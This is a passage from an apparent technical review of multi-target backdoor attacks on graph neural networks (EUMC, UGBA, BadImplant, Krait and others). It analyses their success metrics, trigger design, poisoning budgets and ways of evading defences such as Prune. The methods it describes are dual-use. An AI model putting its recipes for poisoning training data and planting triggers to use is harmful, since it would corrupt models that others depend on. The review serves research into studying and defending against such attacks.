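The method from Chen, Peng and colleagues is an evasion attack, like GCBA's "natural backdoor", because nobody has tampered with the model. They call it a backdoor because the model behaves normally until a specific trigger appears, and because one trigger works on most nodes. The finding that it has no effect on clean accuracy follows from the set-up, since the weights stay the same.

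If an attack uses no poisoned samples, a victim can't detect it by searching the training data. But such an attack requires access to the model's weights, which someone who can only poison data doesn't have.

The results are still useful for judging multi-label backdoors because they show that nine trigger nodes can each make a clean two-layer GCN predict a different label. A baseline that tests the same triggers on a clean model is therefore as important for multi-label backdoors as for single-label ones.

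### One-to-N and N-to-one attacks

In their poster, Xu and Picek train backdoors into GNNs for node classification. In their One-to-N attack, different values of the same trigger lead to different labels. In their N-to-One attack, the backdoor activates only when all N triggers are present. They describe the results as initial and report success rates up to 99.72%.

A maximum is a poor summary of an attack with several targets, because results can differ a lot between labels. In the experiments of Chen, Peng and colleagues, a budget of 50 words gave 97% for one Cora label and 68% for another. The poster's abstract also gives no value for N.

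Using values to select the label has a drawback on graphs, because averaging over neighbours changes them. Suppose a feature is zero in all clean nodes, and the attacker sets it to 1 on the attacked node to get label B or to 2 to get label C. After one plain average over the node and its neighbours, the feature becomes:

| Neighbours | Value 1 (label B) | Value 2 (label C) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
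| 9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

An average of 0.2 stands for B at one node and for C at the other. A model could tell these cases apart if its input also revealed the number of neighbours, but the attacker could more easily use a separate feature for each label. The attack would then have N distinct triggers instead of one trigger with N values.

*M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* reports that an earlier One-to-N attack had lower success rates, particularly after common pre-processing of the inputs, and attributes this to the attack's simple trigger settings.

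In an N-to-one attack, the model can learn to respond to any single trigger if the training data contain the triggers only in their complete combination. To prevent this, the attacker can add correctly labeled samples that contain only some of the triggers. There are 2ᴺ − 2 such incomplete combinations, so two triggers need 2 kinds of extra sample and four need 14.

To establish that an attack is N-to-one, the experimenter has to show that the success rate is high with all N triggers present and stays low when one is missing. The high rate alone isn't enough, because an ordinary backdoor that responds only to the first trigger would score just as well.

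### Does "many" mean only a few labels?

The third early scheme comes from *Multi-target label backdoor attacks on graph neural networks* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024). It is very likely the attack listed as MLGB in the survey by Yang and colleagues, a multi-target attack on node classification from the same year. The survey classes MLGB as "N-to-N" and Xu and Picek's attacks as "1-to-N" and "N-to-1". If N-to-N means that each of N triggers leads to its own label, it is the same rule as one-to-N in the table above, where "one" refers to the input, not the trigger. The name doesn't indicate how large N is.

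Song and colleagues say that "many" in earlier one-to-many and many-to-one attacks refers to only a few labels. This doesn't fit N-to-one attacks as Xu and Picek define them, which have several triggers but only one target label. Song and colleagues may be using "many-to-one" for attacks on several victim classes.

Whether the remark holds for one-to-many attacks depends on what counts as a backdoor. Two years earlier, Chen, Peng and colleagues had reached every label on datasets with three to nine classes, but without planting a backdoor in the model. Among attacks that do train the model, neither the poster's main result nor the "N-to-N" classification is a counterexample. Nine labels is also far fewer than the 40 classes of OGB-arxiv.

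Multi-target attacks on graph classification came later. *BadImplant*, from 2026, describes them as unexplored until then and warns that several triggers in one model can interfere with each other.

### What a failed attack scores

With more than one target, researchers usually report the average success rate over all of them. This average has a floor above zero, which was 33.3% for the three targets on Pubmed. In general, let f_t(v) be the model's output for node v when it carries the trigger for label t. With n test nodes and all K labels as targets, the average is

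$$\overline{\text{ASR}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{v} \mathbf{1}\left[f_t(v) = t\right]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the output matches the target and 0 otherwise. If the output doesn't depend on which trigger the node carries, every node contributes exactly one success in K attempts, so the average is 1/K. This holds however accurate the model is and however unequal the classes are.

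In the experiments of Li and colleagues, who introduced EUMC, the random-subgraph attack scores exactly this:

| Dataset | Classes | 1/K | Random subgraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pubmed, Bitcoin | 3 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Facebook | 4 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Cora, Flickr | 7 | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| OGB-arxiv | 40 | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The scores are the same for three architectures, with and without defences, and the standard deviation over five runs is 0.0 each time. Li and colleagues attribute the poor results to the small number of poisoned nodes and to the difficulty of capturing different features for different labels.

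But even weak triggers should cause some variation, and there is none. A simpler explanation is that the baseline used the same trigger for every label. The original attack by Zhang and colleagues has only one trigger, and Li and colleagues describe their version as injecting a fixed subgraph. If all K labels share that subgraph, it doesn't indicate which label the attacker wants, so the score is 1/K however many nodes the attacker poisons. A fairer baseline would draw a separate random subgraph for each label.

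A score of 1/K can also come from two very different models. One ignores triggers. The other has learned an all-to-one backdoor and gives label B to every node that carries any of the triggers. Leaving out nodes that already belong to the target class would separate the two cases, because a model that ignored triggers and made no errors would then score zero, while the all-to-one model would still score 1/K.

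If the attacker uses only N of the K labels as targets, a model that can't tell the triggers apart scores at most 1/N. It scores less if it sometimes outputs a label outside those N.

### UGBA with one to seven targets

Dai and colleagues designed UGBA for a single target. Li and colleagues extended it by giving each target its own trigger generator, then measured its success on the seven-class Flickr network as they added targets. The last two columns below are simple arithmetic on their results:

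| Target labels | ASR | Maximum if the model can't tell triggers apart | ASR × number of targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 98.1% | 50.0% | 1.96 |
| 3 | 65.5% | 33.3% | 1.97 |
| 4 | 49.2% | 25.0% | 1.97 |
| 5 | 34.6% | 20.0% | 1.73 |
| 6 | 29.9% | 16.7% | 1.79 |
| 7 | 24.7% | 14.3% | 1.73 |

The last column is the average number of labels the attacker can obtain per node. For example, 100 nodes and seven triggers make 700 attempts, so a success rate of 24.7% means about 173 successes, or 1.73 per node.

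From two targets on, this number stays between 1.7 and 2.0, as if the model had learned roughly two of the target labels and none of the others. The rates fall by similar amounts under Prune (from 99.4% with one target to 24.4% with seven) and Prune+LD (from 99.3% to 23.7%), so the filters don't cause the decline.

An average of 1.73 successes per node doesn't show that the model learned two particular labels. It could come from two labels that usually work and five that never do, or from seven labels that each work on about a quarter of the nodes. With all seven labels as targets, one success per node would occur even if the triggers had no effect, so the triggers add only about 0.7.

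Some of the other results suggest that attacks may tend to succeed or fail on whole labels. On a GCN trained on Flickr, GTA scores 28.6% with the outlier filter OD, while DPGBA scores 71.5% with Prune and 85.7% with OD. These scores are almost exactly two, five and six sevenths. UGBA's scores without a filter fit this pattern less well. Its 28.9% on GraphSAGE is close to two sevenths, but its 21.4% on GCN and 23.7% on GAT are not close to any multiple of one seventh. Success rates for each label would show whether attacks do succeed or fail this way.

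### Did the generators run out of capacity?

In their NeurIPS 2025 paper, Li and colleagues blame the trigger generators, which they describe as simple networks with few parameters that capture little about how different subgraphs affect different classes. Their own method therefore replaces the generators with a pool of optimised subgraphs.

The design of the UGBA experiment makes a shortage of parameters unlikely, because each target has its own generator. Adding a third target adds a third set of parameters, and each generator still has only one label to produce. A generator that worked almost perfectly with one target should be large enough to work with several, unless the other targets make its task harder.

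Results from the same paper with every label as a target are also hard to reconcile with the explanation. None of these figures involves a defence, and each is an average over three architectures:

| Dataset | Classes | GTA | UGBA | Labels per node, GTA | Labels per node, UGBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7 | 87.7% | 83.1% | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Flickr | 7 | 93.1% | 24.6% | 6.5 | 1.7 |
| OGB-arxiv | 40 | 68.4% | 63.7% | 27.4 | 25.5 |

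GTA also uses trigger generators, yet its average success rate on Flickr with seven targets was 93.1%. The rate was above 99% on GCN and GraphSAGE, but only 79.9% on GAT, where it varied widely between runs. GTA's original generator uses the node's surroundings as well as its features, so it may be more powerful than UGBA's. But UGBA's generators could produce about 25 labels per node on OGB-arxiv, so a general limit on how many labels generators can handle doesn't explain why they stopped at two on Flickr.

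(GTA's result on OGB-arxiv needs some caution. The success rate and standard deviation are identical for all three architectures, at 68.4% and 1.9 points, which is probably a copying error.)

Li and colleagues offer another explanation when they discuss the low scores of UGBA and DPGBA on Flickr. They say generators are vulnerable under "unbalanced conditions", but don't define the term. If it means unequal class sizes, GTA faced the same ones.

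A lack of poisoned data doesn't explain the difference either. If the attacker divides the budget equally among the labels, Flickr has about 43 poisoned nodes per label, compared with 20 on OGB-arxiv and 14 on Cora, where UGBA did much better. Having fewer poisoned nodes per label could still contribute to the decline from one target to seven, because a single target would receive the whole fixed budget of 300 nodes.

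Unlike GTA, UGBA has a similarity loss, which pulls every trigger towards the features of the node under attack, whichever label the trigger is for. This leaves less room for the triggers to differ. If two of them become nearly identical while carrying different labels, the model is trained on contradictory examples and can match only one of the labels on any given node. GTA has no such constraint, but this leaves it vulnerable to Prune, which lowers its success rate on Flickr to 15.0%, barely above the floor of 14.3%. DPGBA, which constrains its triggers in a different way, falls between the two, at 53.5% without a filter.

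This would be a form of the interference that *BadImplant* warns about, but it can't be the whole explanation. EUMC also uses a similarity loss and still reaches 90.4% on Flickr, so suitable triggers exist. UGBA's generators may fail to produce them there. It is also unclear why the same loss does so little harm on OGB-arxiv, where Dai and colleagues originally set a stricter similarity threshold than on Flickr.

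Two further runs on Flickr could distinguish between these explanations. The first would remove the similarity loss and leave UGBA's seven generators unchanged. If the success rate rose to about GTA's level, the size of the generators couldn't be the cause. The second would keep the loss and enlarge the generators, which should raise the success rate if Li and colleagues are right. Both runs would need a fixed number of poisoned nodes per label, with the success rate measured separately for each label.

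## Can one model hold a trigger for every label?

Two attacks are designed to give every label in a dataset its own trigger. EUMC, by Li and colleagues, targets node classification on graphs with up to 40 classes, and BadImplant targets graph classification with up to ten. EUMC searches for subgraphs that already push a model towards a particular label. BadImplant draws its triggers at random, so the model can learn which label goes with each trigger only from the poisoned data.

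### EUMC: triggers taken from the attacked graph

Li and colleagues released EUMC as a preprint in December 2024 and published it at NeurIPS 2025. The figures below come from the preprint.

EUMC assumes the usual threat model and starts by building a pool of triggers for each label:

1. Train a two-layer GCN on the clean graph, and use UGBA's clustering to choose the nodes to poison.
2. Pick unlabelled nodes at random and collect a small subgraph around each, nearest nodes first. The default size is five nodes.
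3. Attach each subgraph to all the chosen nodes, and measure how much the GCN's predicted probabilities change on average.
4. Discard every subgraph that doesn't raise some label's probability by more than 0.2. Assign each of the others to the label it raises most.
5. For each label, keep the 40 subgraphs with the largest increases.

The score in step 3, which Li and colleagues call the attachment probability shift, is

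$$\text{APS}_t = \frac{1}{|V_P|}\sum_{v \in V_P} \left[ f(v \oplus t) - f(v) \right]$$

where V_P is the set of chosen nodes, f(v) lists the predicted probabilities for node v, and v ⊕ t is the node with subgraph t attached.

Suppose there are two chosen nodes and three classes, A, B and C. Attaching a subgraph changes the first node's probabilities from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), and the second node's from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). The average change is (−0.3, 0.3, 0), so the subgraph goes into the pool for B.

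To make the model label a node B, the attacker takes the subgraph from B's pool whose features are most similar to the node's. They link the node to the most similar trigger node, and to any others whose similarity exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, a trigger whose five nodes have similarities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.25, 0.1 and 0 gets three links. More links make the trigger stronger, but Prune searches for links between dissimilar nodes.

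EUMC then optimises the pool with the same alternating scheme as GTA and UGBA, updating a surrogate GCN five times for each trigger update. It adds a similarity loss like UGBA's for the edges that join a trigger to its node. The sampled subgraphs therefore only initialise the triggers. Li and colleagues argue that the triggers preserve the graph's feature distribution because they come from the graph, but don't report how much optimisation changes the features.

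Calculating the attack loss for every label would take 40 times as long on OGB-arxiv as calculating it for one. EUMC instead draws one random label per node at each step, so the time per step doesn't depend on the number of labels. Training EUMC on OGB-arxiv took 117 seconds, compared with 99 for UGBA and 86 for GTA. The drawback is that with 40 labels, each node-label pair gets only about five updates in 200 epochs.

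### How many labels does EUMC reach?

The table gives success rates without a defence, averaged over GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE. (Bitcoin here is a single network of 203,769 nodes, not the set of 658 small graphs that Zhang and colleagues used.)

| Dataset | Classes | Poisoned nodes | EUMC | Best rival | EUMC, excluding the node's own label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7 | 100 | 97.4% | GTA, 87.7% | at least 97.0% |
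| Pubmed | 3 | 150 | 96.4% | DPGBA, 91.5% | at least 94.6% |
| Bitcoin | 3 | 300 | 90.6% | DPGBA, 80.1% | at least 85.9% |
| Facebook | 4 | 100 | 91.7% | DPGBA, 86.6% | at least 88.9% |
| Flickr | 7 | 300 | 90.4% | GTA, 93.1% | at least 88.8% |
| OGB-arxiv | 40 | 800 | 83.8% | DPGBA, 68.8% | at least 83.4% |

Li and colleagues test each node with every label as the target, including the one it already has. With K classes, attempts that target a node's existing label make up 1/K of the total. The last column shows the success rates without these attempts, assuming they all succeeded. The rates fall by less than 5 points, so EUMC's results don't depend much on whether these attempts are counted.

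On OGB-arxiv, 83.8% means the attacker can obtain about 33 or 34 of the 40 labels for an average node. Without results for each label, we can't tell whether the attack always fails for a few labels or occasionally fails for all of them.

EUMC's 15-point lead over DPGBA on OGB-arxiv comes mostly from one architecture:

| Victim model | EUMC | UGBA | DPGBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 78.3% | 74.2% | 73.7% |
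| GAT | 98.6% | 73.6% | 59.4% |
| GraphSAGE | 74.8% | 43.4% | 73.3% |

It is unclear why EUMC does so well against GAT, since its surrogate is a GCN. On Flickr, GAT was the hardest of the three to attack, with a success rate of 78%.

Li and colleagues write that EUMC has the best results on every dataset except Pubmed, but GTA does better on Flickr with all three architectures when there is no defence. However, EUMC lowers clean accuracy on Flickr by 1.4 points, compared with 3.3 for GTA, and it gets past the Prune defence, which stops GTA almost completely.

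EUMC's clean accuracy was also close to an unpoisoned model's on the other datasets. The Bitcoin result means little because clean accuracy there is 78.3% for every attack, with and without filters. A model that gave every clean node the most common label would also have the same accuracy in every case.

### How much of the work does the poisoning do?

EUMC poisons few nodes per label. On OGB-arxiv it poisons 20 per label, whereas the original UGBA experiments used 160 for a single label. But Cora is so small that the attacker still supplies roughly one in six of the training labels.

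Dividing the budget among many labels also makes the poisoning harder to find. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* points out that the poisoned nodes in a single-target attack usually share one label, which a defender can use to identify them.

If each label has a full pool of 40 triggers, the victim's training data contain at most half of them on OGB-arxiv and about a third on Cora. The attack still works at test time, when the attacker may pick a trigger that was not in the training data. The pools may not all be full, since Li and colleagues describe sampling "hundreds of subgraphs", while 40 labels with 40 triggers each would need 1,600.

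One possible reason is that triggers for the same label resemble each other. Another is that EUMC selects subgraphs that mislead a clean GCN, so many of its triggers may also work on a model without a backdoor, as Chen, Peng and colleagues' triggers did. Li and colleagues don't report how often the triggers fool an unpoisoned victim model, so we can't tell how much of the 83.8% on OGB-arxiv comes from the backdoor.

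### Which parts of EUMC matter?

Li and colleagues changed one part of the attack at a time on Flickr. The figures are average success rates, with the standard deviation for the undefended case:

| Version | No filter | Prune | Prune+LD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 89.4% ± 9.7 | 88.8% | 89.9% |
| Random edges in the initial triggers | 82.0% ± 17.3 | 70.8% | 78.4% |
| Random features in the initial triggers | 61.5% ± 37.3 | 66.1% | 43.4% |
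| Random label for each subgraph | 67.4% ± 34.9 | 66.6% | 79.3% |
| Random trigger from the label's pool | 69.8% ± 35.6 | 74.0% | 77.7% |
| Link every trigger node | 79.7% ± 14.1 | 75.8% | 88.8% |
| Link only the most similar node | 75.3% ± 25.2 | 76.1% | 75.9% |

The full attack did best in every column, and starting from real features seems to matter more than starting from real edges. Most of the changes also made the results much less consistent. A standard deviation of 37 points around an average of 61.5% means the attack worked well in some runs and badly in others.

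With so much variation, the order of the other parts is uncertain. The version that links every node scored 9 points higher with Prune+LD than with no filter. A filter shouldn't help an attack, so differences of that size may be noise.

When subgraphs start with random labels, the attack still succeeds 67% of the time. Optimisation can therefore turn many subgraphs into triggers for labels they didn't originally favour. None of these tests replaces the pool with trigger generators while leaving the rest of EUMC unchanged. That comparison would show whether UGBA did so badly with many targets because of its generators.

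The success rate also varied with the size of the pool, peaking on Flickr at 40 triggers per label. Li and colleagues suggest that larger pools include poorly optimised triggers. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers*, which also keeps a set of triggers, found almost no difference on Cora between 20 triggers and 100. In both attacks, the success rate levelled off at about five nodes per trigger.

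### BadImplant: one random subgraph per label

*BadImplant*, by Khan, Miah and Bi, first appeared in January 2026 under the title *Multi-Targeted Graph Backdoor Attack*. It optimises nothing and needs no surrogate. For each target label, the attacker does the following:

1. Draw an Erdős–Rényi subgraph. The default size is 20% of the average graph, or 10% when graphs average more than 150 nodes.
2. If the dataset has node features, give every trigger node random features within a fixed range. Otherwise, use each node's degree.
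3. Take 5% of the training graphs from every class except the target.
4. Add the trigger to each of these graphs as new nodes, join it to a random existing node by one edge, and change the label to the target.

The attacker uses different graphs for each trigger. Injection leaves the original graph intact, whereas the replacement method of Zhang and colleagues overwrites the edges among existing nodes.

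Khan and colleagues describe BadImplant as the first multi-target backdoor for graph classification. This seems right, but Xu and Picek's 2023 poster and MLGB had already used several targets in node classification. Song and colleagues note that the poster's attack had only a small number of targets, such as 2 or 4. The BadImplant paper cites EUMC but neither the poster nor MLGB.

### Injection against replacement

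Khan and colleagues implanted three triggers in a GCN with each method, using the same trigger sizes, densities and poisoning rates. MNIST and CIFAR-10 are image collections converted into graphs, ENZYMES contains proteins, and the Reddit datasets contain online discussions. The column "labels per graph" is the sum of the three success rates for replacement:

| Dataset | Replacement, three labels | Labels per graph | Accuracy drop, replacement | Injection, lowest of three | Accuracy drop, injection |
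|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.5%, 21.9%, 78.1% | 1.03 | 72.5 points | 99.8% | 0.1 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3%, 99.0%, 99.5% | 2.98 | 0.9 points | 99.9% | 0.8 points |
| ENZYMES | 19.8%, 14.0%, 75.5% | 1.09 | 34.2 points | 89.0% | 3.3 points |
| Reddit-Multi-12k | 58.5%, 87.0%, 57.1% | 2.03 | 0.9 points | 98.7% | 0.5 points |
| Reddit-Multi-5k | 64.0%, 82.3%, 37.4% | 1.84 | 0.1 points | 96.4% | 0.3 points |

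Injection works on all five datasets, but replacement works only on CIFAR-10. Khan and colleagues attribute replacement's failure on the other four to interference between the triggers and to damage to the original graphs.

On MNIST and ENZYMES, the attacker gets about one label per graph with replacement, as we would expect if the model gave a graph the same label whichever trigger it carried. But the MNIST model also misclassifies about 82% of the clean graphs, so interference between triggers can't be the only problem. The same share of poisoned graphs lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than a point. A failed training run or a fault in the implementation seems at least as likely. Khan and colleagues report neither repeated runs nor a test of replacement with a single trigger, which would show whether the number of triggers is the cause.

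Node features may also give injection an advantage. In another CIFAR-10 test, Khan and colleagues set the trigger density to 100%, so all three triggers had the same edges. The attack still succeeded 99.92% of the time for each label, so the model must have distinguished the triggers by their random features. A trigger of only two or three nodes also succeeded at least 99% of the time. Zhang and colleagues' original method changes only edges, and Khan and colleagues don't say whether their version also gives the replaced nodes the trigger's features. If it doesn't, the comparison on MNIST and ENZYMES is partly between triggers with features and triggers without them.

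This problem does not arise with the Reddit datasets, because degree is their only feature. Replacement obtains about two of the three labels there, while injection obtains nearly all three. This is better evidence for injection, but Khan and colleagues tuned the density for these datasets by cross-validation, apparently for their own attack, and used the same value for replacement.

The difference is probably because an injected trigger is almost separate from the rest of the graph. One edge lets in little information from the other nodes, so the trigger's nodes end up with nearly the same representations in every graph. With the default trigger size of 20%, they make up a sixth of the nodes after injection. Suppose the original nodes average (1, 1), the nodes of one trigger average (7, 1), those of another average (1, 7), and the readout takes the mean. The graph's representation is then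 (2, 1) with the first trigger and (1, 2) with the second, which a classifier can easily tell apart.

In replacement, the trigger's nodes keep their edges to the rest of the graph, so the GNN averages their features with those of neighbours outside the trigger. Replacement fails on MNIST, where a replaced node has at least 15 neighbours outside the trigger and about 11 inside it. It works on CIFAR-10, where a replaced node has at most 13 outside and about 18 inside. But it also fails on ENZYMES, where a node has only about three outside and five inside, so averaging in outside features can't be the whole explanation.

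When degree is the only feature, the attacker must choose the trigger's density more carefully. On Reddit-Multi-12k, the best triggers had a size of 10% and a density of 20%. Larger triggers needed lower densities, and in the settings that worked, the average trigger node had roughly two to eight edges. At 100% density, the three triggers would be identical, so the average success rate could not exceed about a third.

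Khan and colleagues also compared ways to choose where the trigger attaches on Reddit-Multi-12k. Choosing a node by its degree or similarity gave attack success rates of 97.8 to 99.4% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 to 3 points. For random placement, they report a success rate over 99.89% and a drop of 0.75 points, but those figures match the CIFAR-10 results. In the main Reddit-Multi-12k results, random placement has success rates of 98.7 to 99.6% and a drop of 0.5 points. Random placement therefore preserves clean accuracy better, with similar attack success.

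### Which test graphs count?

Khan and colleagues write that they add each trigger to the entire test set, which would include graphs that already have the target label. Their own numbers suggest otherwise. ENZYMES has 120 test graphs, and the reported clean accuracies of 59.17% and 55.83% are exactly 71 and 67 graphs out of 120. The attack success rates don't correspond to any whole number out of 120, but they do fit smaller totals:

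| Target | Replacement | Injection |
|---|---|---|
| Label 1 | 20 of 101 = 19.8% | 94 of 101 = 93.1% |
| Label 2 | 14 of 100 = 14.0% | 89 of 100 = 89.0% |
| Label 3 | 77 of 102 = 75.5% | 96 of 102 = 94.1% |

The test set has six classes of about 20 graphs each, so removing the target class leaves totals of 100 to 102. The Reddit-Multi-5k results don't fit the full test set either. Khan and colleagues therefore probably used the stricter rule, at least on these datasets, and described it incorrectly.

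On CIFAR-10, it hardly matters whether the attack success rate includes test graphs that already had the target label. They make up a tenth of the test graphs, and if they were included, removing them would lower a rate of 99.87% to 99.86% at worst.

### From three labels to ten

Khan and colleagues then increased the number of targets on CIFAR-10 from three to all ten classes, and the mean success rate fell only from 99.93% to 99.87%. With that mean across ten labels, no label's success rate could be below 98.7%, which is what it would be if the other nine succeeded every time.

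These successes almost certainly come from poisoning. The triggers are random and the attacker pairs them with labels arbitrarily, so an unpoisoned model would give the intended label only about a tenth of the time. EUMC's successes can't be attributed to poisoning as confidently, because its triggers start out as subgraphs that mislead a clean model.

Clean accuracy fell by 3.13 points with ten targets, from 52.56% to 49.43%. (The text gives 3.3 points in one place and "under 3%" in another.) Khan and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the larger number of poisoned graphs, but they continue to describe the poisoning ratio as 5%. That ratio applies to each trigger and each non-target class separately. With m target labels, c classes of equal size and a ratio r, the attacker poisons

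$$\text{share of the training set} = m\, r\, \frac{c-1}{c}$$

For CIFAR-10 this is 13.5% with three targets and 45% with ten, or 6,075 and 20,250 of the 45,000 training graphs. Khan and colleagues describe combining the poisoned graphs with the "remaining clean data", which suggests that the poisoned graphs replace their originals. If the originals were kept, the poisoned copies would make up 12% or 31% of the enlarged set. *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (2024), a study of backdoors with several triggers outside the graph literature, defines the poisoning rate as the total over all triggers, which avoids confusion with the rate per trigger.

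The same formula makes it possible to compare the runs that varied the number of targets with those that varied the ratio:

| Target labels | Ratio | Share of training set | Clean accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 2.7% | 0.52 points |
| 3 | 5% | 13.5% | 0.75 points |
| 5 | 5% | 22.5% | 1.18 points |
| 3 | 10% | 27.0% | 1.39 points |
| 8 | 5% | 36.0% | 2.46 points |
| 3 | 15% | 40.5% | 2.66 points |
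| 10 | 5% | 45.0% | 3.13 points |
| 3 | 20% | 54.0% | 4.53 points |
| 3 | 30% | 81.0% | 11.33 points |

The drop in accuracy grows steadily with the total share of poisoned graphs, however many triggers they contain. This supports Khan and colleagues' explanation that the model loses accuracy because it has fewer clean graphs to learn from, and suggests that learning ten triggers does little in itself to lower a GCN's accuracy.

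The attacker may not need such a large share. With three targets, a ratio of 1% gave success rates above 99.7%. Ten targets at that ratio would require 9% of the training set, and judging by the table, clean accuracy would fall by less than a percentage point. Khan and colleagues didn't test this combination.

At 5%, ten triggers would be hard to hide from anyone who looks at the data. In each class, 2,025 of the 4,500 graphs would be relabeled, and as many would arrive from other classes, so 45% of the graphs under every label would have a dense block of about 24 nodes attached by one edge.

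The scheme also can't cover much larger label sets at that ratio. When every label is a target, each class has to supply graphs for c − 1 triggers. With 40 equal classes, this would take 195% of the training set. Using each graph for at most one trigger would require a ratio below about 2.6%, and at that limit no clean graphs would remain.

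## Can one rule send every class to a different label?

In an all-to-all attack, one shared trigger moves the model's prediction for each input from its true class to the next label, so the model has to recognise both the original class and the trigger.

*BadNets* (2017), an early study of backdoors in image classifiers, describes how three networks could together send every class to a different label. One classifies normally, another is a copy with its output labels shifted, and a third detects the trigger and selects which output to use. An attacker who poisons data can't add networks, so a single model has to learn the same behavior.

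Some models can't learn it. Suppose a graph classifier averages the node representations and computes each class score as a weighted sum of the result. Suppose also that the trigger's nodes end up with the same representations in every graph. If they make up a share w of the nodes, the score for class c is

$$s_c = (1-w)\,g_c + w\,t_c$$

where g_c is the score of the original graph and t_c is the score that the trigger would get on its own. A correctly classified graph from class A has g_A > g_B, so it can only get label B if t_B > t_A. With three classes, moving B to C requires t_C > t_B, and moving C to A requires t_A > t_C. No three numbers satisfy all of these conditions.

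An all-to-one attack only needs a trigger that scores high for the target label, and a one-to-all attack needs one such trigger per label. In an all-to-all attack, the same trigger has to affect each class differently, so the model must combine it with the original features in a non-linear step. A GNN can do this if the trigger's edges let information flow between the trigger's nodes and the rest of the graph before a non-linear step.

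### What would a failed attack score?

If π_y is the share of test inputs in class y, the attack success rate (ASR) is

$$\text{ASR} = \sum_y \pi_y\, P\left(f(T(x)) = y+1 \;\middle|\; x \text{ in class } y\right)$$

where y+1 stands for the first class when y is the last one. Suppose 50% of the inputs are in class A, 30% in B and 20% in C, and the model is 90% accurate on clean inputs. Three kinds of model give useful reference points:

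- If the model ignores the trigger, every success is an ordinary mistake that happens to land on the next class. The ASR is at most the error rate, 10%. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the two wrong classes, it is 5%.
- If the model gives every triggered input the same label, it succeeds on the class before that label. Always answering B scores 50%, always answering C scores 30% and always answering A scores 20%.
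- If the model shifts every label perfectly, it succeeds whenever it recognises the original class. The ASR is 90% if the trigger hides nothing, but only 70% if the model recognises just 70% of triggered inputs.

Training can easily produce a model that gives every triggered input the same label. If the attacker poisons an equal share of each class, the most common false label is the one that follows the largest class, which is B in the example. A model that detects the trigger but can't tell the triggered inputs apart fits the poisoned data best by giving them all that label. It would score 50% without learning the rule.

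### Graph prompt tuning

Song and colleagues tested all-to-all attacks on graphs with Krait, their attack on graph prompt tuning. The victim model, All-in-One, adapts a pre-trained GNN to a new task as follows:

1. Someone pre-trains a GNN on a source graph, here by contrastive learning, and freezes its weights.
2. For each node in the new graph, the user extracts the subgraph within k edges of it and gives that subgraph the node's label. Classifying a node then means classifying a small graph.
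3. The user attaches a prompt, which is another small graph whose nodes are learnable vectors called tokens. The features of the tokens and of the original nodes determine the edges inside the prompt and between the prompt and the subgraph.
4. The user adjusts the tokens and the other unfrozen parameters for a few epochs, until the model gives the right labels.

Prompts improve the output and triggers corrupt it, but both are subgraphs. Song and colleagues use this similarity to adapt prompt tuning to make triggers.

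In this threat model, the attacker can't alter the pre-training or edit the model's parameters directly, but can read the new graph and the embeddings, and can supply a custom loss function. Such an attacker could be a malicious customer of a platform that supports custom training. A data-poisoning attacker usually has less control because they don't choose the loss.

Song and colleagues describe Krait as the first backdoor attack on graph prompt tuning. *Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors* (2025) instead credits another attack, TGPA, with the first framework, and argues that frozen parameters make a backdoor harder to implant.

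### Choosing nodes by their neighbours' labels

Krait looks for nodes that a GNN is already likely to misclassify. It gives each node v the score

$$h_v = (1 - p_v) \sum_{y} \left| \tau_v(y) - \frac{1}{K} \right|$$

where K is the number of classes, p_v is the share of v's neighbours that have the same label as v, and τ_v(y) is the share that have label y. The first factor is high when few neighbours share the node's label. The sum is high when the neighbours are concentrated in one class. For a node of class A with four neighbours and three possible classes, the scores are:

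| Neighbours' labels | 1 − p | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, A | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |
| A, A, A, B | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.21 |
| B, B, C, C | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| B, B, B, B | 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

A GNN that averages over neighbours is likely to mistake the last node for a member of B. The attacker picks the highest-scoring nodes in each attacked class, leaving out those with many edges. This selection needs only labels and edges, not a trained model, and took less than a second on every dataset.

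However, the score doesn't depend on the target label. The last node scores 1.33 whether the target is B or C, although B should be much easier to reach.

### Making the trigger

Krait has three ways of generating a trigger, and in each case all poisoned nodes share the same one:

- With Invoke, the attacker first runs an open-source prompt tuning model on practice data in which most of the samples under attack, for example 90%, have false labels. The prompt it learns becomes a fixed trigger. If every sample in an all-to-one attack had the target label, the classifier could always output that label, and the prompt would learn nothing useful.
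- With Interact, the attacker gets the victim's own system to generate a prompt for the poisoned nodes and uses it as the trigger. The system then adds an ordinary prompt on top, and training adjusts both together.
- Modify reverses the order. The system attaches an ordinary prompt first, and the attacker adds the trigger to the prompted graph.

Song and colleagues found that prompt tuning moved poisoned nodes closer to the centres of both the right and the wrong class, while narrowing the difference between the two similarities. They therefore add a term to the loss. For a poisoned node j with embedding Z_j, let L_t and L_v be the average embeddings (centroids) of the target class and the node's original class. The centroid loss is

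$$\frac{\alpha}{|V_P|} \sum_{j \in V_P} \max\left(0,\; \beta - \left[\text{sim}(Z_j, L_t) - \text{sim}(Z_j, L_v)\right]\right)$$

where V_P is the set of poisoned nodes, β is 1 and α is 10 in the main experiments. If a node has a similarity of 0.6 to the target centroid and 0.3 to the original one, the maximum is 0.7. If training changes the similarities to 0.9 and −0.1, it falls to zero.

### High success for one target, low for all

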